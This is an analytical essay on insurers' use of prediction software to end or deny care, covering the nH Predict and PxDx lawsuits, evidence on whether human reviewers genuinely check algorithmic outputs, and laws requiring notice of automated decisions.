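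UnitedHealth must also hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It has to name the developers and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and produce the board's records on the tool. The order covers documents about any savings on post-hospital care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. It also covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about that care. These records could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the tool.

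The court refused the plaintiffs' request for nH Predict's source code, data and rules, and for the medical guidelines behind it, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The refusal makes sense in this case, since source code can't show whether a physician opened a file, though emails and staff targets might. But without that material, the lawsuit may never establish how accurate the tool was or whether it tended to predict stays that were too short.

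The plaintiffs also failed to get figures for UnitedHealth's total revenue and profits, disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees, and internal investigations into other algorithms. They wanted records about inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals too, but UnitedHealth provided a declaration that it doesn't use nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict it. The court left for later the main question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

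A Senate investigation helped persuade the court that the earlier records mattered. *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 staff report from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported that UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The court said the rate more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

The increase is large, but it is weak evidence about the software. UnitedHealth started using the contractor and the tool together in July 2019, so denial rates can't separate the effect of one from the other. The rate for 2020 already reflects both, and the pandemic disrupted care and insurers' review rules that year. The figures also concern prior authorization requests, and UnitedHealth says its physicians never relied on nH Predict to deny care in response to those requests. Records from 2017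 to 2019 would allow a better comparison, and the court said information from those years could be circumstantial evidence of a breach.

### What the promise was worth

In the contract claims, the court can't decide whether a patient should have received more care, because Medicare's rules govern that. The plaintiffs therefore need another way to measure what a broken promise cost them. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they propose a "price premium", arguing that members paid for a plan in which clinicians would decide and received a plan worth less. Alternatively, they seek compensation for the breaches themselves.

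UnitedHealth Group responded in August 2026 by asking the court, in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), for permission to add a defence called the filed rate doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts generally refuse to award damages if doing so would mean second-guessing a price that a company filed with its regulator. The bids that Medicare Advantage insurers submit to CMS determine what members pay. The plaintiffs object that UnitedHealth knew about their theory by July 2024 at the latest and waited too long to raise the defence.

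They also cite an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. If UnitedHealth can use the defence and the court follows that case, the damages could depend on whether UnitedHealth told its regulator, CMS, about nH Predict, even though no federal rule required the company to tell its members.

The case will take at least another year. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, the court's permission to represent all affected members. UnitedHealth will probably argue that physicians reviewed each case individually, so no single answer can apply to everyone. Motions to decide the case without a trial are due by 29 July 2027, and the parties should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the lawsuit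 began. By August 2026, estates had replaced three of the plaintiffs listed in the 2025 ruling.

### Paying Humana for individual assessment

The plaintiffs in *Barrows v. Humana* rely even more heavily on the idea that they paid for human judgment. They allege that Humana also let nH Predict decide when to stop paying for care, and that its employees refused to show patients the tool's reports. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, allegedly received seven denials of the same care within 30 days, each after a successful appeal. But their main complaint is that they bought plans that promised individual assessment by medical professionals, and that they would have paid less or chosen another insurer if they had known about the software.

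*Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued in August by the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, accepted that most of these claims concern the service that members bought rather than the benefits that Humana refused. In the UnitedHealth case, by contrast, Tunheim treated every claim as a consequence of a denial. The contract and good faith claims against Humana are on behalf of everyone who bought its Medicare Advantage plans, including members who never asked for care, so a healthy member could have a claim over how Humana would have decided.

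Humana argued that the Evidence of Coverage isn't a contract. The court disagreed, citing the document's own words, "part of our contract with you". Humana also pointed out that CMS forbids plans from misleading members and can punish those that do. The court replied that, if the allegations were true, Humana's tactics would prevent any case from getting through the appeals process for review.

The court also allowed the plaintiffs' unjust enrichment claim, which alleges that Humana kept money for a service it did not deliver. One sentence of the opinion lists this claim among those that federal law displaces, but the court's reasoning and its formal order both allow it. Tunheim had dismissed the equivalent claim against UnitedHealth because those plaintiffs based it on medical payments they should have received.

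The fraud claim comes closest to a general duty to tell people about software. The plaintiffs say Humana should have told them before they enrolled that an algorithm would determine their cover. To win, they must show that Humana had a duty to disclose this but did not, that its silence led them to buy the plan, and that they lost money as a result. Humana replied that a duty to disclose could come only from the Medicare Act, in which case federal law would displace the claim. The court let the claim proceed because it would only have to examine whether Humana's contract misled members by not mentioning the software. The court did not say where a duty to disclose would come from, so the plaintiffs still have to establish one.

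The plaintiffs will also have to put a dollar value on human judgment. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond what members already pay for Medicare, so it is hard to say what discount a fully informed member would have demanded. Some members might not have cared who decided as long as the plan covered their doctors. Surveys or the prices of competing plans could provide an estimate, but nothing in the ruling suggests that the plaintiffs have one yet.

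### A medical director who only pushes the button

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* involves cruder software and a more direct ruling on how much a doctor's signature counts. It concerns employer health plans, which fall under a federal law called ERISA rather than Medicare's rules. According to the complaint, Cigna's PxDx algorithm identifies claims for treatments that don't match preset criteria, and Cigna's doctors then reject those claims in batches without opening patients' files. The plaintiffs allege that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

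At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. A doctor who approves a list of several hundred denials with one click may not have looked at any of them, so the average doesn't show that each request was reviewed for 1.2 seconds.

A program that checks whether a test matches a diagnosis could be right almost every time, and a doctor might add little by repeating the check. But Cigna's plans allegedly promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, according to the complaint itself, doctors used PxDx to deny the claims.

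The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Employer plans often give the company that runs them discretion to interpret their terms, and courts then overturn only unreasonable interpretations. The court held that even under this lenient standard, Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button".

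In this ruling, the court interpreted the plan's words and applied them to facts that it assumed were true, so Cigna can still try to prove that its doctors did more. But the ruling undermines the easiest defence of rubber-stamp review, which is that a doctor signed off. It doesn't establish how much more than sign a doctor has to do. The physician in the invented case who read only a one-page summary did more than push a button, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether that physician made the decision.

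The Cigna plaintiffs could also use a California statute that lets only a licensed professional deny care as medically unnecessary. The court observed that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. ERISA overrides many state laws on employer plans but makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance, and the court found that this statute qualified. The law governing Medicare Advantage has no equivalent exception, so a similar state law could not help the plaintiffs who sued UnitedHealth.

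### The denial letter that named the algorithm

Julie Kessel, a medical officer at Cigna, stated in a declaration that whenever the company denies a claim through PxDx, it sends the patient and the provider a separate letter. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had no such letters in their cases and offered no evidence to contradict Kessel. The court therefore found that PxDx had not handled their claims and dismissed their complaints about the algorithm, with permission to try again.

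Unlike most of what the judges decided in these cases, this finding was based on evidence. It is only as reliable as Cigna's practice of sending the letters. If Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, as the plaintiffs alleged, a missing letter would prove nothing, but they had no evidence for that allegation either. A company that consistently notifies people when it uses its software can therefore defend itself against lawsuits from people whose cases the software never processed.

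Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, did receive a letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed Rentsch's claim. Rentsch says the letter meant nothing at the time, or at least that Rentsch did not know about the practice until the news organisation ProPublica published an article about it in March 2023. The lawsuit began four months later.

By then, two of Rentsch's claims were too late. The plan allowed three years to sue for unpaid benefits, and Cigna dated the denial to February 2018. A court can extend such a deadline in extraordinary circumstances, but this court refused because the letter had named PxDx. It held that not knowing about the algorithm was "at best" excusable neglect. The claim under California's unfair competition law had a four-year limit, which can start later if a reasonable person would not have discovered the facts sooner, but the court rejected that argument too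 because of the letter.

Rentsch's third claim, that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plan, survived. Under ERISA, the three-year limit for such a claim starts only when a person actually knows about the breach, with a separate limit of six years from the breach itself. The court accepted that the letter might have given Rentsch reason to find out about PxDx, but held that actual knowledge requires more. Cigna therefore gained some legal protection by naming the algorithm in a letter, although a patient who read the name "PxDx" in 2016 would have had little chance of learning what it did.

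## How to tell whether a human review is real

The physician's signature in the invented case can't show whether the review was real. Judging how carefully reviewers work requires looking at their behaviour over many cases, especially those where the software was wrong.

### Why reviewers approve without examining

An honest and competent reviewer can still rubber-stamp decisions. Suppose a physician has eight hours to decide 60 cases, or eight minutes for each. If a nursing facility's record takes 20 minutes to read, the physician has to rely on summaries.

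Automation bias can affect even reviewers who have enough time. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) explains that this bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't alert them. In the invented case, the physician might end cover because the tool predicted a 17-day stay, and the coordinator might not ask for a new prediction after the chest infection because nothing on the screen suggested it. Green says training can reduce this bias but can't eliminate it.

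Agreeing with software is also usually less work than disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system if correcting them took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers at an insurer may also worry about blame. A physician who extends a stay beyond the prediction has to defend that choice if the patient did not need the extra days, while one who follows the prediction can cite the tool as the reason.

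Some reviewers lack the information or authority to do a proper review, however hard they try. A physician who can't open the therapy notes won't discover an infection recorded in them, and one whose manager reverses every extension has no real authority to decide differently.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

The override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that human reviewers change. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of people got the third profile, which left most of them with no support available. Counsellors interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the profile the software assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58%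 of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

A counsellor who wanted to change a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

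But the override rate understates how much the staff influenced the results, because they also chose which of the fixed answers to enter. Homelessness wasn't among the 22 answers listed for a question about what made it hard to find work, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for some homeless people. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some staff adjusted the profile to suit the client, while many others left the final decision to the computer. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work.

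Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. The score determines how much protection she gets. Officers accept the score about 95% of the time, officials said in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same figure. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the Eticas report relied on limited data. These reports may therefore all be repeating one old measurement.

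It is also hard to say how many of the scores that officers accepted were wrong. Spain's Interior Ministry says that 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" score reported being harmed again. Those figures are disturbing, but they don't establish how many scores were wrong, because a lower-risk group can still include many women who are later harmed. A judicial review covered 98 killings, and in 55 of them VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. The scores failed to identify many women in mortal danger, but that count doesn't show how often an officer had information that should have led them to raise the score.

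### Child-welfare staff who noticed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided the best field evidence that reviewers can resist wrong outputs. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each case, based on the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will call about the child again. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

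For a time, the tool wrongly read some items in families' records as zero, so staff saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study 11,802 referrals. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that got the label by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

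Staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's correct records. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed and had the authority to disagree with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they couldn't test each separately, and they ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Extra work doesn't always stop reviewers from disagreeing, since the county required a supervisor's approval for some overrides and staff still declined to investigate about a third of the cases labelled mandatory.

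This success may not extend to every kind of error. Staff could discover a missing record by checking the file, but they would have had more trouble noticing that the model gave too much weight to a record it had read correctly. Even with the records available, they investigated most of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory.

Reviewers may also resist software for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock crime-prediction system. They followed its recommendations when these matched their intuitions, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might catch some of the software's errors, but they would also keep their own prejudices. In another pair of experiments, participants judged teachers with the help of performance predictions. They deferred to an algorithm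 no more than to a human expert, but were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which outputs are wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each read 40 mammograms with AI ratings, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Some of this difference comes from correct ratings helping the radiologists, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones.

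More recent experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in to wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger.

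*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 out of 560. This is lower than the rates in the mammogram results, but the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and experts had no wrong advice to resist. The chance that an expert gives in when the advice is wrong must therefore be higher than 7%. An insurer could make its reviewers look better in the same way, by dividing the errors they missed by all the cases they handled.

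*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it didn't measure how often people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

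An insurer's physician who accepts a wrong end date may send home a patient who still needs skilled care. But rejecting a correct date is also a mistake, because the plan then pays for care that Medicare doesn't cover. Reviewers who reject a lot of advice therefore aren't necessarily good at finding errors.

### Whether people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small difference. A person with a good tool can do worse than the tool alone and still do better than the person would alone, so some accounts misread this work when they say that combinations did worse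 than either partner alone.

These experiments tested systems that are now old, so the average is weak evidence of how well people work with current AI. According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were more likely to succeed on tasks that people did better than AI, and this pattern may last longer. People who are worse at a task than the software may find it hard to tell which of its outputs to change. If so, reviewers may add less as the software improves, unless they have information it lacks, such as the chest infection in the invented case.

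People and software can also work together without one checking the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only one kind. People and AI made different errors, which tended to cancel out. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may repeat its errors, which removes this advantage. Green notes that results improved in some experiments when people were asked for a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. Before showing physicians the predicted date, an insurer could have them record how much longer a patient needs skilled care.

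### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others emphasise that staff may use their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect. They often accept an algorithm's wrong outputs and, as Huq also pointed out, their overrides can make decisions worse. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

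Organisations often suggest explaining the software's output to reviewers, but Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. It is also hard for reviewers to supervise a tool that an agency bought because it predicts better than they do, since judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that human oversight legitimises flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of rearrest, in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the tool is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and if it does change decisions, it raises the concerns that worried the court. This is less contradictory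 than Green suggests, since a score could make no difference to Loomis's sentence and still properly influence a closer case. But Green is right that the judge's discretion did not make the score more accurate.

Oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but the department's leaders chose to use such an unreliable system.

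The Allegheny County study is the strongest evidence against Green's claim that people can't provide effective oversight. Green acknowledges it but gives more weight to the many studies with worse results. Those studies are a good reason to doubt an untested review process, but they don't show that every process fails, and the hotline staff had advantages that many reviewers lack. Reviewers can also be worth having even if they slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary days. A fault like the one in Allegheny County can affect thousands of cases before anyone repairs it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such faults are always possible. An experiment that measures average accuracy with a working tool doesn't measure how much reviewers help during a fault.

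Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test. The examples show courts and officials using human oversight to defend particular tools, but not how often governments would have rejected a tool if they couldn't promise oversight. It is also possible that some agencies require human review because they know a tool is imperfect, and would otherwise use it without review.

Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. The proposal does not call for removing the reviewers. A private insurer has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but a regulator could still require evidence that the insurer's reviewers catch errors. With that requirement, the regulator would answer much of Green's criticism without assuming that human review always fails.

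### What an override rate can prove

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 10% of them, or 1,000, wrong. If reviewers override 1% of its outputs, they change 100 decisions, so they correct at most 100 of the 1,000 errors.

The same reasoning works for any tool. If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers override it in a share *o*, they catch at most *o/e* of its errors, because correcting an error requires an override. If *o* is equal to or greater than *e*, the override rate doesn't limit how many errors they could have caught, and they might have caught all of them or none.

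Reviewers usually catch fewer errors than this, because some overrides are mistakes. If a share *p* of the overrides are correct, reviewers catch *p × o/e* of the errors. For a yes-or-no decision, each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so the error rate after review is *e − (2p − 1) × o*. If the original error rate *e* is 10% and the override rate *o* is 1%, reviewers who are right in 80% of their overrides reduce the error rate to 9.4%, while those who are right in 30% raise it to 10.4%. Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. An insurer might still accept a few more errors if they did less harm, since wrongly ending a patient's care can be worse than paying for two extra days.

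A low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the tool may be accurate. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, reviewers who override one output in 1,000 may have caught every error. Other people may also have corrected errors before the reviewer saw them. In the invented case, the coordinator could recommend more days, and a physician who saw only the remaining cases might rarely have reason to disagree. An insurer should therefore count changes at every stage, including those that staff make by entering different information, as the Polish counsellors did.

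The bound can be used to test an organisation's claims even when nobody knows the tool's error rate. Reviewers can catch at least half of the errors only if the tool's error rate is no more than twice their override rate. If an insurer has an override rate of 1% and says its physicians catch most errors, it is also claiming that its software is wrong in less than 2% of cases. The recorded overrides in Poland could have corrected half of the errors only if the profiling tool was wrong in at most 1.16% of cases, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire that had no answer option for homelessness. For VioGén, where officers change about 5% of scores, the limit would be 10%.

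Regulators should be wary of setting a minimum override rate. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But if reviewers had to disagree with 5% of outputs, they could meet the target by changing decisions at random, and an insurer with an accurate tool would have to ask its staff to introduce errors.

### Five ways to check a review

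| Measure | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether the reviewer thought about the case during a longer review |
| File access logs | Which documents the reviewer opened before deciding | Whether the reviewer weighed them; what the reviewer learned by telephone |
| Override rate | The most errors that reviewers could have caught, if the tool's error rate is known | Whether the overrides were correct; corrections at other stages |
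| Agreement with a blind second reviewer | How often the tool was probably wrong, and whether the first reviewer noticed | Errors that both reviewers make |
| Seeded-error test | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to include |

Time per case is easy to measure and can expose the worst reviews, such as the alleged average of 1.2 seconds at Cigna. But an average can hide rushed reviews. If a physician approves 90 cases in ten seconds each and spends an hour on each of another ten, the average is just over six minutes. An auditor would learn more by comparing the full range of times with how long a careful person takes to read files of different lengths. Long times are weaker evidence of a real review than short times are of a rushed one, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

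File access logs can show whether the physician in the invented case could have weighed the full record. A physician who opened only the one-page summary and didn't telephone the facility could not have done so. The log should also show when the reviewer first saw the software's output, since someone who already knows the answer may look only for evidence that supports it. But a log can't show whether a physician studied the therapy notes or just scrolled through them because the insurer was checking.

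In a blind second review, another qualified person decides the case from the full record without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose an insurer does this for 400 cases in which the software proposed ending cover, and the second reviewer disagrees with the software in 60 of them. Careful clinicians sometimes disagree, so a third reviewer, also working blind, examines those 60 and agrees with the second in 40. If the insurer counts those 40 as errors, the software was wrong in 10% of cases. If the original physicians overturned the software's proposal in only four of those 40, they caught one error in ten.

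The overall rate of agreement would hide this failure. If the original physicians made no other changes, their decisions would match the final verdict in 364 of the 400 cases, or 91%, while a physician who approved everything without looking would match it in 90%. Agreement with the software is an even weaker measure, because someone who agrees with a correct recommendation may have examined the case carefully. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, nevertheless uses such agreement to measure automation bias. The useful figures are how often reviewers changed wrong outputs and how often they changed correct ones.

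In a seeded-error test, an organisation tests human review directly by placing cases with known wrong outputs among a reviewer's real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. Dratsch and colleagues did something similar in the laboratory, and the software fault in Allegheny County had much the same effect by accident. An insurer could take closed cases in which independent clinicians agreed that the patient still needed skilled care, attach a prediction that the stay should end, and send them to its physicians. Because the cases are closed, no patient loses cover if a physician misses the error.

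The test should also include closed cases with correct predictions, or a physician who rejected every prediction would get a perfect score. The planted errors need to be realistic and fairly rare. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the AI's ratings were wrong, and reviewers who see errors that often may be more alert than those who see one a month. Reviewers may also behave differently if they recognise the test cases.

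The test takes a long time when errors are rare, because a few results prove little. If physicians catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Very bad results are easier to interpret, since if physicians catch none of 30, their true rate is probably below 10%. An insurer can get enough cases sooner by combining results from many physicians, but then a physician who approves everything might go unnoticed.

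An insurer that designs its own test also has a reason to plant obvious errors, such as a prediction for the wrong patient. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the errors itself, preferably from mistakes that blind reviewers found in real cases. The regulator could test the contractor in the invented case with records in which a patient fell ill after the tool made its prediction. If most of the contractor's physicians still approved the original end date, the patient's family would have good reason to doubt that the physician who signed on day 14 had considered the chest infection.

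## When to give the notice and what it should say

In the invented case, the patient gets a letter on day 15 and has until noon on day 16 to appeal. A notice saying whether a machine or a human made the decision is useful only if it arrives in that letter or earlier and a sick person, or a relative helping them, can understand it quickly. Lawmakers have already written requirements for this kind of notice in several ways, mostly outside health insurance.

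| Rule | When the person learns | Decisions covered | What the organisation must disclose | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, public bodies | With the decision | Individual decisions based wholly or partly on an algorithm | Use of an algorithm, its purpose, the right to details | Fully automated decisions are void |
| Quebec | No later than the decision | Exclusively automated decisions | The automation; reasons and main factors on request | Penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
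| Canada, federal departments | Before the decision, with an explanation afterwards | Decisions that software makes or assists | That software will be involved; how and why the department decided | Internal government measures |
| California, from 1 January 2027 for existing uses | Before use | Significant decisions in which software replaces or substantially replaces a person | Purpose, how the software works, rights to opt out and to get information | Fines |
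| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | On reading the privacy policy | Significant decisions that software makes or directly and substantially contributes to | Kinds of decisions and personal information | Civil penalties |
| UK, since February 2026 | No fixed time | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; ways to contest it | Fines |
| US credit law | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | Refusals and other adverse decisions, however made | Specific reasons, or the right to request them | Lawsuits and regulatory action |
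| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | Decisions that software materially influences | Use of software; after an adverse decision, its role | Penalties, usually after a chance to fix the problem |

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, never took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes its repeal to mounting concern about overregulation. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original was due to apply. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes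 that a legal challenge by xAI might delay the new law.

### Before, with or after the decision

Australia's rule is the least useful to someone who has just received a refusal. An organisation has to describe its automated decisions in its privacy policy, but it doesn't have to send the policy to anyone. A journalist could use these policies to compare companies, but a patient with a day to appeal is unlikely to look for one.

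California requires notice before a business uses the technology, generally when it collects the data. Early notice makes sense there because people can often opt out and have the business decide another way. Without that choice, they could do little with the information, and many would forget it before they were refused. California's list of significant decisions includes lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare services, but not insurance.

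Quebec has the simplest deadline. A business must disclose the automation by the time it tells the person the decision. The person can then ask for the reasons and put their case to an employee who is able to review the decision. If the decision in the invented case counted as exclusively automated, the disclosure would have to be in the day 15 letter.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires two notices. The first comes before the software is used, and can be a prominent public posting or link. The second is more useful. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what the decision was and what role the software played, and explain how to request human review. Thirty days may be soon enough for someone refused a mortgage, but in the invented case the physician signed on day 14, so the description could arrive on day 44, four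 weeks after the deadline to appeal.

The patient wouldn't receive either notice anyway, because Colorado's law exempts health plans from both. The plans only have to give patients a "general notice of use of advanced technologies", which they can include in other paperwork.

When to give notice depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a health plan needs to know how the plan generally makes decisions, while someone refused care needs to know how the plan decided their case. A law can require both notices, as Colorado's does, but the second should arrive with the decision, or at least well before the deadline to challenge it.

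### Whether a human reviewer removes the duty

Quebec, the UK and California require notice only when a decision is made without enough human involvement, though they define that involvement differently. As under the GDPR, an organisation can avoid the duty by adding a reviewer or by claiming that its existing reviewer does enough. This has mattered more in the UK since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general restriction on solely automated decisions, except for those that use health data and other sensitive information. Organisations there may now automate more decisions, so people depend more on the remaining safeguards, including information about the decision and a way to contest it.

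The rules in France, Canada, Australia and Colorado also cover software that only helps a person decide. Canada's rule is a directive from the Treasury Board, which oversees the administration of the federal government. The directive's requirements increase with the system's assessed impact. It gives departments detailed instructions, but it isn't a statute and doesn't apply to private insurers or banks.

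Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the decision, whether a loan officer or a program made it. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, so a lender that uses scoring software has to work out which facts lowered the score. The applicant might learn that their debts were too high for their income, which they can check, but the lender doesn't have to say whether anyone looked at the application.

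One odd exception is that if the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the notice to state that the credit agency did *not* make the decision. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice came close to the opposite view, that an agency does make the decision when lenders follow its scores closely.

Giving reasons works well for credit decisions because the applicant can usually correct an error or apply elsewhere. It works less well in situations like the invented case, where a letter could give an acceptable reason for an end date that actually came from a prediction.

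### France's missing statements

A French law passed in 2016 requires administrations to include a statement on individual decisions when an algorithm contributed to them. Under data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* (2020), the official guidance, an Excel workbook counts as an algorithm, and so can a scoring grid on paper. Anyone who receives the statement can ask for more detail, and the administration must then explain how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to the person, and what operations it performed.

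The government opposed requiring the statement in 2016, preferring to let administrations judge when to inform people. The Senate added it because people can't ask about an algorithm if they don't know it exists. In 2018, a Senate committee noticed that administrations were reluctant to comply and proposed making decisions without the statement void. The government accepted the penalty but limited it to fully automated decisions, where it has applied since July 2020. It argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* that the statement could be a substantive safeguard only for those decisions.

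The people who most need to be told are those who would not otherwise suspect that a computer made the decision. Someone who applies online and gets an answer within seconds can guess it, but someone who gets a letter signed by an official has no reason to, even though the official may have only accepted a computer's score.

*L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) examined 163 French rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone had invoked the duty. Only one court, in Cergy-Pontoise in December 2022, annulled a decision because the statement was missing. The case concerned a demand to repay housing benefit.

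Most of the other claimants were also fighting demands to repay benefits. They suspected that the family benefits agency, CNAF, had picked them for investigation using a score that estimates the risk of overpayment. Judges almost always replied that the score had only triggered a check and that an official had then made the decision. In eight rulings, judges rejected the argument because the decision did not rest solely on an algorithm, although the 2016 provision contains no such condition. In 37, they treated the statement as a formality for obtaining documents, with no bearing on whether the decision was lawful. In five, they faulted the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had been used, which is hard to do when the administration has left out the statement that would have revealed it.

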